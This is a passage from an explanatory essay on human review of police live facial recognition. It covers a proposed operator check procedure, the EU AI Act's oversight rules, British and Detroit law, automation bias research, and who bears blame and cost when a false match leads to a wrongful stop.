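The operator's screen shows the two pictures without the score, the name or the offence. It also shows planted pairs during the shift, so he does not know whether the software matched this one. He records "same", "different" or "cannot tell", and how sure he is. At the same time, the engagement officer judges the pictures on her phone without hearing his opinion.

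The screen then shows the operator whether the pair was a test. If it was real, he sees that the score was close to the threshold and may withdraw his approval, but he cannot change "different" to "same", because the score would then override the check. The officer approaches only if both of them answered "same", and she starts by asking the woman who she is, before anyone restrains her.

Later, a supervisor samples the approvals and rejections and asks the operator to explain some of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of review, which looks for patterns across many decisions, from real-time checking of single outputs. The review is also the place to compare operators' errors by age, sex and ethnicity.

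| Step | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Hide the score and the offence at first | Face-matching experiments with members of the public |
| Mix in planted pairs | Borrowed from baggage screening; rarity effect also found in face matching |
| Record a judgement before seeing the score | Borrowed from other AI-assisted decisions, with mixed results; bias persisted in face matching |
| Show how close the score was to the threshold | Borrowed from aviation; one supporting face-matching study |
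| Require two independent judgements | Reasoning from error rates; pairs who were not independent did no better in flight simulation |
| Forbid changing "different" to "same" | Untested |
| Speak to the person before restraining her | Observed in London's police trials |
| Make operators explain sampled decisions | Borrowed from flight simulation |

Researchers have observed only the conversation on the street in real surveillance, and nobody has tested the whole procedure. A force could test it by using it in a random half of its deployments, then comparing the two halves on how many planted errors operators caught and how many correct alerts they lost.

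The procedure also has to be quick. If each look takes six seconds and the operator looks twice while the officer looks once, the check takes about 12 seconds, and the woman walks about 16 metres in that time. If the two judgements do not arrive in time, the default for a missed court date should be to let her go. A force might choose differently for someone likely to hurt people that day, but it should make that choice when it compiles the watchlist, before the operator has only a few seconds to decide.

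## Can a legal duty of human review protect people, and who is to blame when it fails?

A police force can choose to check alerts carefully, but the people it stops can insist on this only if the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that identifies people at a distance by their faces. Britain has no equivalent statute, and rules in the United States vary from place to place.

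### What European law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026). Suppliers must also enable these people to stay aware that they may trust the output too readily, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that mentions a cognitive bias.

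Awareness may not help much. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its false instructions. While the Act was being drafted, the European Parliament cited experiments and warned that keeping a person in the loop would not always work as a corrective. The final text omits that warning.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the awareness duty falls only on the supplier. The supplier designs the screen, but the police force decides how many alerts an operator handles, how long the operator has for each, and what happens to an operator who rejects a correct alert. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to choose competent overseers. A regulator would also find it hard to prove automation bias, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased person would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's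 accompanying technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A stadium might therefore need two reviewers while a police force using the same software needs only one, although the police have far more power over the person they stop.

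The waiver makes some sense on a street, where the person may walk away before a second check is finished. But British forces already have an engagement officer who looks at the match. If that officer judged the pictures before hearing the operator's opinion, a similar team could come close to meeting the two-person rule without extra staff.

### Live identification in public

Legislators relied less on the reviewer when they wrote the rules for live facial recognition. They acknowledged in the Act's introductory text that the technology's immediacy leaves "limited opportunities for further checks or corrections". Article 5 bans police from using it in public places except for three purposes, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. Police may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may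 also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, each country has to pass its own law allowing the practice, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they have to stop and delete everything if the application fails. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person.

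The Act does not apply to London's police, but their deployment in Victoria shows how strict these conditions are. Under the Act, each of the thousands of names on the watchlist would have had to fit one of the three purposes. Searching for a man only to check whether he was obeying court restrictions would probably not have qualified.

Article 5 also forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect that is based solely on the system's output. This adds little protection if an operator's quick approval is enough to make the decision no longer based "solely" on that output.

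The ban on software that infers people's emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so it would not stop an airport from using software to look for frightened passengers, as officers in the American SPOT programme did by eye. Article 14 could still apply if the software counts as high-risk.

### When the European rules take effect

The ban on live identification has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems such as facial recognition were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, as set out in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

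At the end of 2026, the two-person check is not yet binding. Systems already in use when it takes effect have longer to comply. The amending regulation exempts them until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that starts using a system in 2027 could have almost three years before Article 14 binds it.

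### Britain and Detroit

Big Brother Watch (2026) complains that facial recognition has spread across British police forces and companies without any legislation written for it. The main limits come from human rights, data protection and equality law. In the leading case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, Cardiff campaigner Ed Bridges objected that police cameras had scanned his face in a shopping street and at a protest.

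In 2020, the Court of Appeal accepted that the intrusion on Bridges himself was proportionate but ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also assessed the privacy risks inadequately and had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not think this was enough to meet the force's equality duty, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

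The government has since proposed a specific law. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, with a response due within 12 weeks. The headings of Liberty's *New Legal Framework for Law Enforcement Use of Biometrics* (2026) show that the Home Office asked what police should be allowed to use the technology for, who should authorise that use, and whether police should be able to search other public records.

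The official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras called for "a meaningful regulatory regime" (Webster (2026), in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*). The legal scholar Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommended an Act of Parliament for the general rules and safeguards, with secondary legislation for the details. Until Parliament passes such a law, no statute sets how much time an operator must have for each alert or what share of errors he must catch.

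Detroit's rule came from the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Under a settlement reached in June 2024, the city's police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result or a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The police also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review cases since 2017 in which it helped them obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

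Detroit's rule is easier to enforce than the awareness requirement in Article 14. A judge can check a case file for evidence besides the match, but cannot see whether an operator was aware of his own bias. The rule also prevents police from treating an operator's approval as corroboration, since it is only another opinion about the same two pictures. It would help less on a London street, where an officer must decide whether to approach someone within seconds, too quickly to look for other evidence.

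### Does a duty of review legitimise flawed systems?

Of the 41 policies that Ben Green surveyed, some restricted decisions made by software alone, some stressed that staff could overrule the software, and some required staff involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them let government agencies use software that makes mistakes or that the public distrusts, as long as a person reviews the results. People cannot review the results well, so the mistakes continue, but the agency can now point to the reviewer as a reason to trust the system and can blame the reviewer when it fails.

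The AI Act bans police from using software that relies solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit an offence. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts" about a crime. This exception is reasonable if the officer starts from those facts. But if he sees the prediction first and then looks for facts to support it, the file may look much the same.

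Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review both, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Gaube and colleagues agree that poor oversight can create an "illusion of human control", but they think good oversight is possible. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers might take over when a system fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The last is much harder, and a review can be useful without achieving it. In London's early trials, for example, operators probably spared some innocent people a stop, even though they approved many false matches.

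Reviewers also need real power to refuse. Article 14 requires that they be able to override the system, but doing so can put their careers at risk. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that some doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that guides prescribing, risk being labelled "overprescribers" and even losing their licences. They also cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted tools that predict reoffending but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. A surveillance operator is similarly unlikely to reject a doubtful match if his supervisor will reprimand him for letting a wanted man go.

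Both sides want evidence that reviewers catch errors, and they differ mainly over what should happen until someone has it. For systems that lead to stops and arrests, Green's answer is better. A police force can test its operators with planted pairs of faces at little cost, so it has no good excuse for presenting them as a safeguard without testing them. But Green's test should also take into account the faults of operators working without the software. The operators Norris and Armstrong observed disproportionately followed black people and teenagers, and keeping out imperfect software would not solve that problem.

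### Is the operator at fault?

Suppose the software matches Ruth, who is walking toward a station, with a woman wanted for burglary. The wanted woman has a mole on her cheek and Ruth does not, but the operator approves the match. An officer handcuffs Ruth and holds her for 20 minutes until she proves who she is.

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operator shows automation bias only if he had access to evidence against the match. They call the bias "weak" if he never consults that evidence and "strong" if he considers it but follows the machine anyway.

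| What the operator did | How Jovchevski and colleagues would classify it |
|---|---|
| He had time to compare the faces but looked only at the software's verdict | Weak automation bias, a form of negligence |
| He noticed the missing mole but trusted the software more than his own eyes | Strong automation bias, a form of deference |
| He thought the match was wrong but feared a reprimand for rejecting it | Deference caused by the institution, and not automation bias |
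| He had so many alerts that he could not reasonably compare the faces | A result of unreasonable workload, and not automation bias |

The operator is clearly at fault in the first case, because comparing the faces was his job and he could have done it. In the last case, the fault lies with whoever gave him the work. Many real cases fall between these two. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if a person with the right expertise could have recognised it with "optimal cognitive effort". Nobody sustains such effort for a whole shift, so ordinary care would be a fairer standard for blame.

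Jovchevski and colleagues use Klingbeil's game to support the existence of strong automation bias, in which people see the evidence and disregard it. Players had to decide whether to cooperate with a partner. Among those who had judged their partner very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent did so when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

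Jovchevski and colleagues are less convincing when they use Rosbach's pathology experiment. The pathologists replaced their own estimate with the AI's in 67 of 560 cases, which improved the result in 29 and worsened it in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as strong automation bias, but a bad result alone cannot show that a pathologist was to blame.

Jovchevski and colleagues offer two arguments for why strong automation bias is wrong, one of which concerns the operator's autonomy. An operator who approves a match he believes is wrong acts against his own judgement. They admit that this argument does not cover an operator who is unsure and sensibly trusts the software more than himself. They add that someone who defers despite contrary evidence may no longer see himself as entitled to decide, and that employers can encourage this by requiring long explanations for every disagreement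 with the software.

Their other argument, about what the operator owes Ruth, draws on the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics of those weapons argue that respect for human life requires a person to make the moral judgement about killing, since a machine cannot appreciate what a life is worth. A person who simply passes on the machine's verdict has not made that judgement. Similarly, they argue, the operator should be able to justify the stop with reasons about Ruth, such as the features of her face. The software is usually right, which is a reason to trust it, but they do not think that is enough when the stakes are high. They even suggest that a mistake an operator makes by deferring to the software is morally worse than the same mistake made by a fully automated system that someone had openly authorised to decide.

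This comparison is plausible if the police have promised the public that a person will decide, because the operator breaks that promise. Without that promise, it is harder to accept, since Ruth spends the same 20 minutes in handcuffs. The software's record is also evidence about Ruth. If 99 in 100 of its alerts are right, she is probably the wanted woman unless a specific fact, such as the missing mole, counts against that.

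Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational when it clearly outperforms people at a task they cannot check. So if the operator reviewing Ruth's face match could not have told the two women apart, he did nothing wrong by deferring, but his review could not have protected her either.

### Responsibility without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that operators often take the blame for systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the organisation that runs it. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators drew much of the blame for not realising that a valve was stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received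 the signal to close.

If Ruth complains, the force might find that the operator made an error, send him for retraining, and leave the threshold and workload unchanged for the next operator. Elish's account explains why this happens, but an operator who had ten quiet seconds to compare two clear pictures still had enough control to deserve some of the blame.

A force could distinguish the two cases by showing the same pair of pictures to 20 other operators, with the same time limit and interruptions. If 18 of them also approved the match, the job would explain the mistake better than his own fault would. If only two did, he would bear more of the blame. The test could excuse a whole team that had become careless, but then the managers who let that happen would share the blame.

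The argument for holding the force responsible is that it had more control than the operator. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe a philosophical account of "meaningful human control" in which the process that leads to a decision must respond to reasons for and against it, and somebody must own that process. A hurried glance between radio calls fails the first condition, because even a strong reason such as the missing mole might not change the outcome. The managers who chose the watchlist, the threshold and the staffing arguably own the process more than the operator does, and they could have tested it before Ruth walked past.

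The supplier is responsible for what it designed and what it disclosed. If its screen displayed "MATCH" in large letters over a score barely above the threshold, it helped cause the mistake. It would be less to blame if it had warned the force that one person could not handle so many alerts and the force had ignored it. Instructions can also shift blame unfairly. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if the technology causes harm, it will matter whether the reviewer followed the instructions. A supplier can easily tell operators to examine every match carefully, which makes any error they miss look like their fault.

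If responsibility is shared, the operator, the police force and the supplier can each blame the others. Excusing operators entirely could also make them less careful, since students in Skitka's experiments made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. A force can avoid both problems if it asks operators to explain how they compared the pictures but pays for the harm itself, a cost that operators would otherwise have little reason to consider.

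### What can the person who was stopped do?

English law already puts most of the cost on the force. A chief constable is liable for wrongs officers commit in the course of their duties, so Ruth could sue for false imprisonment without proving which employee was careless. She could also complain to the force about her treatment, or to the data protection regulator about the use of her image.

Ruth might still lose in court even though she is innocent. An arrest can be lawful if the officer reasonably suspected her of a crime and reasonably thought the arrest necessary, and a court might decide that a match approved by a trained operator was a good reason for suspicion. The operator's check, which failed to protect her, could then weaken her claim. If the officer had only questioned her and she had been free to leave, she would probably have no claim for false imprisonment.

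In the EU, people can complain to the authorities that supervise AI systems. The Act also gives them a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in certain decisions that seriously affect them. An explanation could help Ruth bring a claim, but the Act itself gives her no right to compensation. Williams received $300,000 from Detroit more than four years after his arrest. Few people held for 20 minutes could expect a lawyer to take on such a long case.

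It would be even harder for Ruth to make the supplier pay for a design that encouraged automation bias, because she would have to show that the operator would not have made the same mistake anyway. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students accepted 52 per cent of the pairs of different people when the label wrongly read "same", and 31 per cent when the label was "unresolved". If the wrong label never prevented a mistake, the chance that it caused a particular one is:

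(0.52 − 0.31) / 0.52 ≈ 40%

Civil courts usually require a claimant to show a probability above 50 per cent. On these figures alone, Ruth and everyone else in her position would lose, although the label caused two in five of the mistakes. They could win on figures alone only if the label more than doubled the error rate.

If police paid a fixed sum for every wrongful stop, nobody would have to prove why the operator made the mistake. At £300 a stop, the Metropolitan Police would have paid at most £3,000 for the ten false alerts it reported in the year to September 2025, or about £3 for each of the 962 arrests the cameras led to. At the same rate, the 14 mistaken stops in the force's earlier trials would have cost £4,200, or £525 for each of the eight correct stops. The payment would therefore give forces a reason to fix or abandon inaccurate systems while adding very little to the cost of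 accurate ones.

Ruth would first have to know that a false match had led to the stop. The officer would need to tell her so at the time, and the force would need to keep both pictures, the operator's answer and a record of how long he took.
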